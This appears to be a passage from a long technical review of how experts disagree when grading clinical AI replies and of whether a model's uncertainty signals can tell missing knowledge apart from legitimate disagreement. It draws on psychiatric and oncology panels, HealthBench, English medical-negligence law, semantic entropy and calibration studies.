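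Since each outlook belongs to one person, the study can't separate a school of thought from an individual's habits. Without C's scores, the largest gap on boundaries falls from 1.69 points to 0.28. The interviews came after the scoring and included questions about why the psychiatrists' scores differed, which encourages people to explain their scores in terms of principle. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it unlikely that three unusual people produced all of the disagreement, but an even split in one poll could come from scatter as easily as from rival standards.

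Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. That description is fair for the result on boundaries. For the other factors, the study shows that experts disagreed, but it does not yet show that they held different standards.

### Why HealthBench shows so little of this

Differences in strictness among the physicians who graded for HealthBench explained only 2.4% of the variance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the psychiatrists' results, because the published figures measure different things. An ICC of 0.087 means that 8.7% of the variance comes from the replies, whereas the 2.4% is the share that comes from the graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* compares its 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 for clinicians in another study, which could cause the same confusion.

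The two studies are closer when the spread between graders is expressed as a percentage of each scale. The HealthBench physicians' overall strictness had a standard deviation of about 6.6% of the scale. The psychiatrists' averages over all eight factors had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, or 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. On the boundaries factor alone, the standard deviation was 0.91 points, or 23%.

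Pooling the factors hides most of the difference, because C was the strictest on boundaries and the most lenient on harm. HealthBench's 2.4% for general strictness pools 34 criteria in the same way. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treated each criterion, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance they had previously assigned to the criteria. That would be roughly 8%, more than three times the share for general strictness. Some of it may reflect which cases each physician graded, but some may reflect differences in standards that the 2.4% does not capture.

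The scales matter less than one might expect. With a yes-or-no mark, a 4.3 and a 4.8 for harm would both pass, but A and C would still differ widely on boundaries. If a 4 were the pass mark, A would pass at least 170 replies and C at most 28. Three language models, voting by majority, classified about 70% of HealthBench's criteria as normative, meaning that they call for a judgment of what a reply ought to do. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but the features of wording and length that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

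The size of the panel probably matters more. One physician with an unusual rule has little effect on a panel of 186, while psychiatrist C supplied a third of the psychiatrists' scores. HealthBench therefore better shows how common large differences in strictness are, and the psychiatric study better shows what such a difference looks like on a single criterion.

### When the profession votes

A profession sometimes acknowledges that its standard is unsettled in a particular area. At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on treatment questions for which the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios of early breast cancer* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared four models' answers to 81 of the 2025 conference's multiple-choice questions with the votes of 61 to 69 experts per question.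 The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer versions have since replaced.

The models chose the panel's most popular answer on 54% to 64% of the questions, compared with about 30% for guessing. On the 66 questions with at least three options, they chose one of the panel's top two answers 77% to 89% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On questions with only two options, the models' 65% agreement was not clearly better than guessing.

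The models agreed with the panel more often when the panel's consensus was stronger. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured consensus on a scale where 0 is an even spread over the options and 100 is unanimity. With four options, a 40% vote for the leading answer scores 20 and a 70% vote scores 60. Each additional point multiplied the odds that a model matched the panel by 1.04, so a rise from 20 to 60 multiplies them by nearly five. The models matched the panel less than half the time when consensus was weak and 75% to 100% of the time when the panel was almost unanimous.

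This resembles the result for anaesthetists and is based on far more questions. But a randomly chosen panellist would show a similar pattern, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays. The study does not compare the models with individual panellists, so we can't tell whether 54% to 64% is worse than an expert would do.

The causes of disagreement are clearer from the review of individual questions. On 40 of the 81 questions, no more than two models matched the panel. An oncologist from the research team judged that the models had reasoned badly or lacked knowledge on 18 of these, given a defensible alternative on 14, and offered a useful insight on eight. One error was to assume that an immunotherapy that works before surgery would also work after it, although trials had found otherwise.

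The experts had gathered because the evidence was ambiguous, but 18 of the 40 questions with weak agreement still involved a fault in the models' answers. A model's divergence from experts can therefore be a fault even when the experts disagree with each other. Not all the faults were simply due to missing knowledge. On seven questions no model mentioned an important drug trial, although one of the models applied that trial's results correctly on other questions.

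One reviewer made the judgments behind the counts of 18, 14 and 8, with both the panel's and the models' answers in view. Such judgments are hard to make. In one of the eight "insights", all four models judged a patient's eligibility for a drug by the stage of her cancer after treatment, whereas the relevant trials used the stage before treatment. The reviewer credited the models with a defensible argument for treating less, but another reviewer might have classed their answer as an error.

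### Criteria with a right answer

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, models that grade clinical text written by other models. It proposes that a team sort its grading criteria by what disagreement among clinicians would mean for each one, before anyone measures that disagreement.

Some criteria have a right answer. If a doctor told a patient to seek emergency care if her chest pain returned, the written note either includes that instruction or leaves it out. When clinicians disagree about this, some of them have made a mistake. *Adjudication*, a review by further experts, can correct it, and the team should score the judge against the corrected answer. Other criteria, such as whether a note is complete enough, allow defensible differences. For these, Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep the clinicians' disagreement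 and report whether the judge falls within their range, and where. They would also check whether using a different defensible answer would change the conclusions.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist supplied the reference answers.

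The same reasoning applies to a model that drafts replies to patients. Adjudicators can check whether the draft about urinary symptoms mentions the earlier infection, but there is no single right answer about which of two recognised guidelines to follow. Separating these two kinds of question would also help with the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, which combines them. Adjudicators could settle whether a reply contains a disclaimer, and the psychiatrists could then disagree about whether it needs one.

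A range is easy to fall within, however, when the clinicians' scores are far apart. For the 163 replies that A scored 4 and C scored 2, any score from 2 to 4 is within the range. Adding clinicians can widen the range but never narrow it, and one careless clinician can widen it a lot. Abou Mrad and colleagues present their requirements as proposals that still need testing, and they do not specify how to decide whether an outlying opinion belongs in the range.

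### A responsible body of opinion

English courts have faced that problem for decades, because they must often judge a doctor whose colleagues disagree about what she should have done. Under the rule from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority. *Bolitho* (1997) added a limit. A doctor with such support can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is reasonable or responsible, according to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*.

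In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023), the UK Supreme Court applied both rules to a Scottish appeal. A man of 39 had died after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. His family argued that a cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe such drugs even to a patient without pain, because reducing the inflammation would reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit for a patient without pain, and saw a risk in the man's history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found that neither view was unreasonable or lacked logical support, so it was not his place to prefer one, and the cardiologist could rely on the second expert's view.

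The court's test is stricter than checking whether an answer falls within a range, because the court examines the reasoning behind the opinion. The three doctors who prescribed an antibiotic could defend their decision if they were following a recognised guideline, but not if they had overlooked the patient's remark about her last infection, even if many colleagues had overlooked it too. Researchers could examine clinicians' reasoning in the same way to exclude careless answers from the range before comparing a model with it.

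The legal test sets only a minimum, so an answer can meet it without being the best available. Critics also object that the test lets doctors set their own standards. Courts rarely use *Bolitho* to reject a professional opinion, so a weak practice with respectable supporters will often pass the test.

The law also limits how far a doctor can rely on one side of a professional disagreement when advising a patient. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the *Bolam* test determines which alternatives are reasonable. As Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains, a doctor cannot then mention only the option she prefers. In the urinary case, following either guideline might protect the doctor, but the patient may still be entitled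 to hear about the other.

### Averaging experts who hold different standards

When experts differ, developers commonly train or test a model on the average of their scores. Averaging is meant to cancel scatter. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC from 0.269 to 0.525 over all factors, and from 0.087 to 0.223 for boundaries. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues class as excellent, would take nine similar psychiatrists over all factors and 32 for boundaries.

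A larger panel of experts gives a more reproducible score, because the averages of two large panels would be close to each other. Jafari's statement to Stanford HAI that the number of experts makes no difference, whether three, ten or 1,000, is therefore wrong if the aim is a reproducible score. But a reproducible average need not describe a standard that anyone holds. When A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the scale means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction. Neither psychiatrist thought that, and the reply may contain no disclaimer at all. Training a model on such averages steers it toward replies that nobody on the panel recommended.

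The problem is more obvious with treatments. Giving half a course of antibiotics while waiting for the culture would follow neither guideline. Developers can avoid such a compromise by taking a majority vote, but the result depends on which doctors they invite. A panel of seven doctors trained under one guideline and three under the other will produce a different "correct" answer from a panel with those numbers reversed. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that aggregation is a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and which patients bear the risk.

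Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they score anything, and keeping the scores separate by outlook. This would also test their own theory better, because the declared outlooks could fail to predict the scores. But a chatbot for the general public has to send one reply, and they concede that it can't determine which outlook suits the next user. Someone still has to choose an outlook, although keeping the scores separate makes that choice visible.

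Averaging is also legitimate when experts differ only in degree. If they disagree only about how much warmth a reply should show, the midpoint may be acceptable to all of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* notes that adding graders makes the average more reliable if the disagreement is momentary, but gives a better picture of how opinion is distributed if the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. It makes sense to average among experts who share a standard, which removes the scatter in their judgments, and to report the standards separately when they call for different actions.

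### Uncertainty that a percentage does not capture

More evidence could settle some disagreements about standards. A trial could show how often patients with returning symptoms recover without a culture, and how much resistance each policy causes. But doctors who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much discomfort a patient today should accept to slow the spread of resistance among future patients.

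*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of uncertainty *hermeneutic*, or interpretive, because people can legitimately understand the same situation in more than one way, and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty. Its main example is a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. A model can estimate the probability of each medical condition, but the doctor must also decide whether to ask directly about abuse and what to write in the record, when either could put the patient in danger. The paper argues that a percentage is the wrong form for this uncertainty, and that the model should instead suggest that the doctor consider the patient's family circumstances and give her more time to talk.

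They are also wary of mathematical methods for combining moral views, which they think favour agreement over discussion. Professions work out their standards partly by arguing about them, and a system that gives a combined answer could end the argument too early. They want doctors, ethicists and patient advocates to decide together how a model should express such doubts.

A percentage can still describe how doctors divide. If 60 in 100 would record their suspicion of abuse and 40 would not, a model's answers can match that split or miss it, as in the urinary case. But the percentage doesn't include the doctors' reasons. The 40 may fear that a violent partner will read the record, and a doctor who knows this can find out whether the partner has access to it. Delacroix and colleagues support their argument with examples and no experiments, so we don't yet know whether giving doctors percentages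 weakens their judgment. Their examples make a good case for reporting each side's reasons along with the split.

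## Can the model's own uncertainty show that it lacks knowledge?

A clinic can't ask a panel of doctors about every patient's message. If the model's own behaviour showed when it lacked knowledge, doctors could check only those drafts. Researchers have developed several signals to detect this. They work fairly well on questions with one right answer, but they don't reliably distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has learned that several answers are acceptable.

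### Four signals

The most direct signal is *stated confidence*, in which the model reports how sure it is. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) measures this in two steps. The model first answers the question, then receives the question and its own answer and gives a number for how certain it is. A related method skips the second step and uses the probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote.

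*Semantic entropy* measures the spread of meanings across repeated answers. Suppose the clinic's software has the model draft ten replies to the message about the returning urinary infection. A smaller language model compares the drafts in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, so "please bring a sample first" and "we need a culture before treating" count as one answer. The software calculates the entropy from each group's share of the drafts. Ten drafts with the same meaning give 0, while five that ask for a culture and five that prescribe an antibiotic give 0.69 nats. Tomov and colleagues draw 30 answers instead of ten and weight each by its probability under the model.

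*Mutual information* measures disagreement among several models:

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the models

Here p is one model's distribution of answers and p̄ is the average of all the models' distributions. If one model always asks for a culture and another always prescribes, their average is 50 to 50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If each model instead asks for a culture in half its drafts and prescribes in the other half, the average has the same entropy, but so does each model, so the mutual information is zero. Models that consistently give different answers can't all be right, whereas models that are split in the same way may reflect a question that is open.

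In theory, the comparison should cover every version of a model that its training data could have produced. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, point out that there is no practical way to calculate this for language models. Tomov and colleagues therefore use three existing models from different companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

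A *probe* is a small statistical model that uses a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Tomov and colleagues record the activations at the end of the question, just before the language model starts to answer, and train the probe to predict the language model's epistemic uncertainty from them. Training the probe requires questions whose right answers the researchers already know.

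Researchers judge these signals in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A *ranking score* is the probability that the signal assigns higher uncertainty to the worse of two cases. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ranking score is 0.5, so a clinic couldn't use its confidence to decide which drafts to check.

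### Why one right answer makes the signals work

When a question has only one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, the true distribution puts all the probability on that answer. The model's epistemic uncertainty, which is the KL term in the earlier equation, then reduces to −ln p(insulin), so it depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer.

High entropy now reliably indicates that the model lacks knowledge. A model that divides its answers evenly between two hormones gives insulin a probability of at most a half, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats. Low entropy is less conclusive. If a model puts 95% on one hormone, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.05 nats if that hormone is insulin and 3.0 nats if it is the other one. But Tomov and colleagues prove that a model with a low average error can't often be confidently wrong, so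 low entropy usually means that the model has the knowledge.

The same argument applies to mutual information. It cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged answers, so a high value means the average is spread out and therefore far from the single right answer. No such proof exists for probes, so only experiments can show whether they work.

### The same split, right or wrong

Suppose the model splits its drafts about the urinary message 50 to 50 between a culture and an antibiotic. If doctors also split evenly, the model matches them and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If every doctor would ask for a culture, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.69 nats. The drafts are the same in both cases, so the semantic entropy and any other number the clinic could calculate from the drafts are the same too.

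Tomov and colleagues give a short general proof that a model's distribution of answers, p, does not determine its epistemic uncertainty. If the doctors' distribution is identical to p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the doctors all give the answer that is least likely under p, the epistemic uncertainty is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability under p, which is at least ln K when there are K possible answers. For a model that asks for a culture in 70% of its drafts and prescribes in 30%, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1.20 nats.

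Comparing models doesn't remove the problem. If three models are each certain of a different reply, the mutual information between model and reply is as high as it can be for three models. Yet if doctors split evenly among those three replies, the average of the models' predictions matches the doctors' split exactly.

The proof applies only to signals computed from answer distributions, not to probes or to models trained on pairs of answers to the same question. It also assumes that the clinic knows nothing else about the question. If nine in ten messages of a certain kind have only one acceptable reply, an even split among the drafts is good evidence that the model lacks knowledge. The proof rules out a signal that works on every question, but a signal can still be useful where questions with several acceptable answers are rare.

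### Trivia questions with several answers

Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions that can have more than one right answer, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. One question asks for a component of the "fire triangle", and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They used counts of Wikipedia passages as a stand-in for the true distribution, and found 31 passages for heat (35%), 32 for fuel (36%) and 25 for oxygen (29%). A language model checked that each passage stated the fact.

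They then tested two versions of each of the three models, one after its initial training and one tuned to follow instructions. For comparison, they used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset with one right answer per question.

| Signal | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
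| Probe, linear | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe, small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Across all the signals tested, ranking scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and from 0.49 to 0.67 on the other two datasets. Mutual information was among the best signals on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*.

In the Gemma 3 family, semantic entropy's score on MAQA\* fell from 0.69 for the 1B model to 0.52 for the 27B model, even though its score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the smallest models often have not learned any of the right answers, so the variation in their answers does reflect missing knowledge. A larger model's answers may vary because it has learned several right ones.

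The experiment's main weakness is that it treats Wikipedia counts as the truth. If a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle and always says heat, it is always right, but by these counts it has an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.9 nats because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. The person asking would not call that a lack of knowledge. Such cases are probably common, since the instruction-tuned models gave a single answer to most questions even when several were correct. Tomov and colleagues repeated the test with counts from two other large text collections and got similar scores, which shows that the counts are reproducible. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a perfectly informed model would answer in those proportions. The mathematical proof doesn't depend on the counts.

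Tomov and colleagues also conclude that no signal clearly beats chance on these questions, but that is too strong for AmbigQA\*. With Gemma 3 12B's answers, the signals scored 0.71 to 0.75 on AmbigQA\* at separating questions with more than 0.69 nats of epistemic uncertainty from those with less, compared with 0.53 to 0.63 on MAQA\*. They attribute the difference to the many AmbigQA\* questions that have close to one right answer, as expected from the argument about rare exceptions.

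The paper's conclusion from the probes, that the activations contain no further information about epistemic uncertainty, is less certain than its conclusion about semantic entropy. A probe can also fail because it has too few examples to learn from, and MAQA\* has only 468. But the probes did little better on AmbigQA\*, which is five times as large, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

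### Several answers inflate the signals, and missing details deflate them

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, check only whether each answer is correct, so they don't rely on Wikipedia counts. They wrote 539 questions in three versions. The first has one right answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third omits a detail needed to answer. They tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their score measures how much accuracy improves when the model withholds its least certain answers. It ranges from 0, for withholding answers at random, to 1, for choosing perfectly which ones to withhold.

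| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with questions missing a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse in both of the harder settings, but none fell to chance level. Semantic entropy therefore still helps find wrong answers to questions with several right ones, even though it is a weak indicator of how closely the model's answers match Wikipedia's proportions. Finding wrong answers is closer to what a clinic needs. Stated confidence had the largest average drop in performance, but the drop varied greatly by model, with the method remaining competitive for GPT-4.1 and doing far worse for Llama 3.3 70B.

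The two harder settings distort the signals in opposite directions. If a question has three equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets only a third, so the model looks uncertain even though any of its answers would be correct. When a detail was missing, the models almost never asked for it. They settled on one reading of the question and answered it consistently, so they looked more certain than they did on questions they got wrong. A low uncertainty score is therefore no evidence that the model has the information it needs. In the urinary case, a model that can't see the chart might prescribe the usual antibiotic in all ten drafts. Its semantic entropy would be zero, although the chart shows that the patient's last infection was resistant to that drug.

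One possible remedy is to estimate separately whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a classifier to do this and used its output to adjust the weight given to an uncertainty score. For example, the question of how many levels Pac-Man has can be answered with 256, or with 21 if one counts only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. The estimated chance that the model's answer was wrong was 74% using semantic entropy alone and close to zero using the adjusted method.

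For one 14B model on AmbigQA questions, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513, on a scale like the one Goloburda and colleagues used. But it added only 0.016 when the researchers combined six uncertainty signals. The classifier is not very good, with ranking scores of about 0.61 to 0.73. It also needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, so a clinic would have to label its own messages first.

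Nahum and colleagues propose listing the plausible interpretations of a question and estimating ambiguity from those rather than from answers, so that the model's ignorance of the answer is less likely to distort the estimate. This method could reveal that a patient's message is unclear, but it would miss an unsettled standard, because doctors can interpret the message the same way and still follow different guidelines.

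### Confident errors that other models expose

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, look for such errors by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Their epistemic term is how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers, minus how much the model's own answers differ from one another.

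Suppose the model prescribes an antibiotic in every draft, while three of four other models always ask for a culture. If replies are counted as either matching or not (the actual method uses a graded measure of text similarity), the model differs from itself 0% of the time and from the others 75% of the time. The epistemic term is the second figure minus the first, or 0.75. It measures confident disagreement and can mislead when the model's own answers vary. If the model splits its drafts 70 to 30 and the others all give its majority reply, it differs from them 30% of the time and from itself 42%, so the term is negative. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore add the term to the model's disagreement with itself, and the total is how much the model's answers differ from those of the other models.

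In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this total was on average better than self-disagreement at ranking wrong answers above right ones on each of ten tasks, using the same number of sampled answers. The largest gain in the ranking score was 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the epistemic term was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it detected errors that self-disagreement missed. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the ranking score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close to chance. Newer models have since replaced both.

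These results can be reconciled with those of Tomov and colleagues, who found that disagreement between models worked well on TriviaQA but was useless on MAQA\*. Hamidieh and colleagues report that their term works best when a question has one correct answer. On such questions, models that answer correctly agree, while the others tend to make different mistakes. When several answers are correct, two models can disagree and both be right.

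The two studies also measure different things. Hamidieh and colleagues test whether a particular answer is wrong, while Tomov and colleagues test whether the average of several models matches a whole distribution. If doctors are evenly split on whether to prescribe, a model that always prescribes is badly wrong about the distribution, yet each of its replies may be acceptable. A clinic should give more weight to the first kind of test if it wants to catch bad replies, and to the second if it wants to know whether the model represents professional opinion.

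For the urinary message, how useful the comparison is depends on the cause of the disagreement. If there is a settled rule about infections that return within weeks, a model that never learned it will probably answer differently from models that did. If two guidelines conflict, models may disagree because they follow different ones, and their disagreement would not show that any of them lacks knowledge.

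Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models with similar training data can agree on a wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that this makes epistemic uncertainty look lower than it is. Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than more complex selection methods. But these models probably still learned from much of the same public text. If most of that text predates a change in a guideline, every model may recommend the old treatment, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

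### Tests on medical questions

Most medical tests of these signals use exam questions, which are designed to have one right answer, so they show how the signals perform under favourable conditions. Testoni and Calixto tested ten publicly downloadable models on 1,810 such questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy was the best signal overall. With fairly random sampling, its ranking scores ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models.

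They also tried a signal that needs less computation, using two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They counted the tokens (words or word fragments), questions and uses of "Wait" in those steps, then trained a simple formula to predict errors from the three counts. On the common specialties, the formula reached ranking scores of 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy, which required ten answers per question.

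The scores depended heavily on the specialty. Semantic entropy's ranking score was 0.90 in cardiology but 0.75 in gastroenterology, even though GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of questions correctly in both. A hospital that tested semantic entropy only in cardiology would overestimate how well it works in gastroenterology.

Testoni and Calixto also describe GPT-4.1 as well calibrated, but some of the supporting figures can't be right. In speech-language pathology, it answered 31% of questions correctly and had a ranking score of 0.50, yet its two calibration errors averaged just 0.016. One of those errors is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which can't be that small when confidence ranks answers no better than chance. All the other models scored about 30% in this specialty, including some that exceeded 80% in every other one, so the answer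 key may be wrong.

Open models are often badly overconfident when researchers measure confidence as the probability a model gives its chosen option. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,552 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors sit to enter specialty training. Average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76. A version of one model with extra medical training was less overconfident but also less accurate, and its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

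The models' confidence also did not reveal bad reasoning. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to explain each option and had another language model compare the explanations with doctors' published commentaries. In 13% to 38% of correct answers, the model had rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason, and its confidence did not help identify these answers. These percentages depend on the grading model's judgment, but a doctor who relies on a high confidence score could still accept a bad argument along with the right answer.

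Overconfidence also occurs outside medicine and in larger models. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open and closed models on various reasoning tasks and found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models became more overconfident about their wrong answers as they put more effort into reasoning. Reported uncertainty was more informative in *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams. Models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported low uncertainty, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose.

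None of these tests used legal questions or the strongest models of late 2026, so the medical scores may not carry over to either. The mathematical argument still applies to law, where a question about a filing deadline usually has one right answer and a question about whether to settle often has several defensible ones.

### What a calibrated 70% means

Poor calibration is often easy to correct. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found two open models strongly overconfident on medical questions in both languages. It removed most of the calibration error by adjusting a single number, the *temperature*, to make each model's probabilities less extreme. This adjustment does little to change how the answers rank by confidence. Withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

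Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* rewarded a model for stating a confidence p along with its answer. The reward was 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. On factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Training also widened the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A weak form of this signal was already present in the model's activations before training, which suggests that its original statements of confidence had left out information it already held.

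But a clinic that trained a model in this way would have to decide which replies count as right. Suppose it scores each draft against the reply of whichever doctor is on duty, and 70% of doctors would ask for a culture. A model that knows everything relevant should state 70% confidence in that reply. A model that has never learned the rule about returning infections might also state 70% on a message where every doctor would ask for a culture, because that reply is right for 70% of the messages the model treats as similar. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second would benefit from more knowledge.

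## What do several expert answers to the same case reveal that one cannot?

If a clinic has only one doctor's answer to each message, it can't tell whether a model's 70% confidence reflects disagreement among doctors or gaps in the model's knowledge. A second doctor's answers to the same messages can distinguish the two.

### Two worlds

Suppose a model gives the culture reply a probability of one half on each of 1,000 messages. If doctors split evenly on every message, the model's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If instead all doctors would ask for a culture on 500 messages and all would prescribe an antibiotic on the other 500, its uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because the model doesn't distinguish the two groups.

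| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor asks for a culture | 50% | 50% |
| Two doctors both ask for a culture | 25% | 50% |
| Two doctors both prescribe | 25% | 50% |
| Two doctors differ | 50% | 0% |

If one doctor replied to each message, the clinic would see about 500 requests for a culture in either world and would find the model perfectly calibrated. If two doctors replied to each message, they would agree on half the messages in the first world and on all of them in the second.

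Most real sets of messages fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of all doctors who would ask for a culture on a particular message. If two doctors answer independently, the probability that both ask for one is s². Averaging over the messages to which the model gives the same probability, and writing A for the culture reply:

P(both A) − P(A)² = average of s² − (average of s)² = variance of s

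This is the variance the model has not resolved, or how much medical opinion differs between messages that the model treats as alike. It is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the first world and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the second.

Suppose that, for the model that says 70%, both doctors ask for a culture on 55% of the messages. The unresolved variance is then 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. It would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if doctors were unanimous on every message, so about 29% of the variation in replies comes from differences the model missed between messages. The other 71% comes from doctors disagreeing about the same message.

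The 0.29 is also the doctors' kappa on these messages. The doctors agree on 70% of the messages and would agree on 58% by chance. If doctors agree more often than chance on messages that the model can't distinguish, they must be responding to something the model doesn't detect. This calculation needs only two answers per case, which most of HealthBench has.

### When the experts are not independent

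The formula assumes that once we know the message, knowing one doctor's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. Suppose that in the first world half the doctors trained under each guideline, and the clinic always pairs doctors from the same medical school. Every pair agrees, so the formula gives 0.25, even though the model has missed nothing in the messages. If the clinic pairs one doctor from each school, the two never agree and the formula gives −0.25. A variance can't be negative, so a clearly negative result is a sign that the two doctors' answers are not independent. Drawing both doctors at random from the whole profession avoids these problems, provided they don't confer.

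*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, a 2022 paper, models how experts' answers depend on one another. Its model allows similar experts to share the same random influences on their answers, and uses the answers to infer which experts belong in the same group. If ten doctors form one such group, their ten answers may carry little more information than one.

Random sampling does not help with errors that the whole profession shares. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images of skin lesions that both image-classification models and dermatologists consistently got wrong. On these images, kappa between the dermatologists and the reference labels was 0.08, compared with 0.61 on control images. That low agreement is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the images, but kappa among the dermatologists was higher, at 0.275. The 0.08 and 0.275 figures use different versions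 of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dermatologists made some of the same mistakes. The formula would count a model's failure to predict those mistakes as missing knowledge.

### Training a model to predict the second answer

A clinic can't collect two doctors' answers for every new patient, but the method in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) needs them only for training. The model learns to predict one expert's answer, and then a second expert's answer after seeing the first. The paper compares seeing the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

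On a new case, the model proposes an answer y, treats it as if an expert had given it, and predicts the second expert's answer. The unresolved variance is then:

V = p(y) × [p(second expert gives y, after seeing y) − p(y)]

This is the earlier formula rearranged, because p(y) times the second probability is the chance that both experts give y. In the first world, after the model learns that one doctor asked for a culture, its probability that the next doctor will do the same stays at 0.5, so V is 0. In the second world, that probability rises to 1, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The earlier impossibility proof does not apply because the training pairs contain information that single answers lack.

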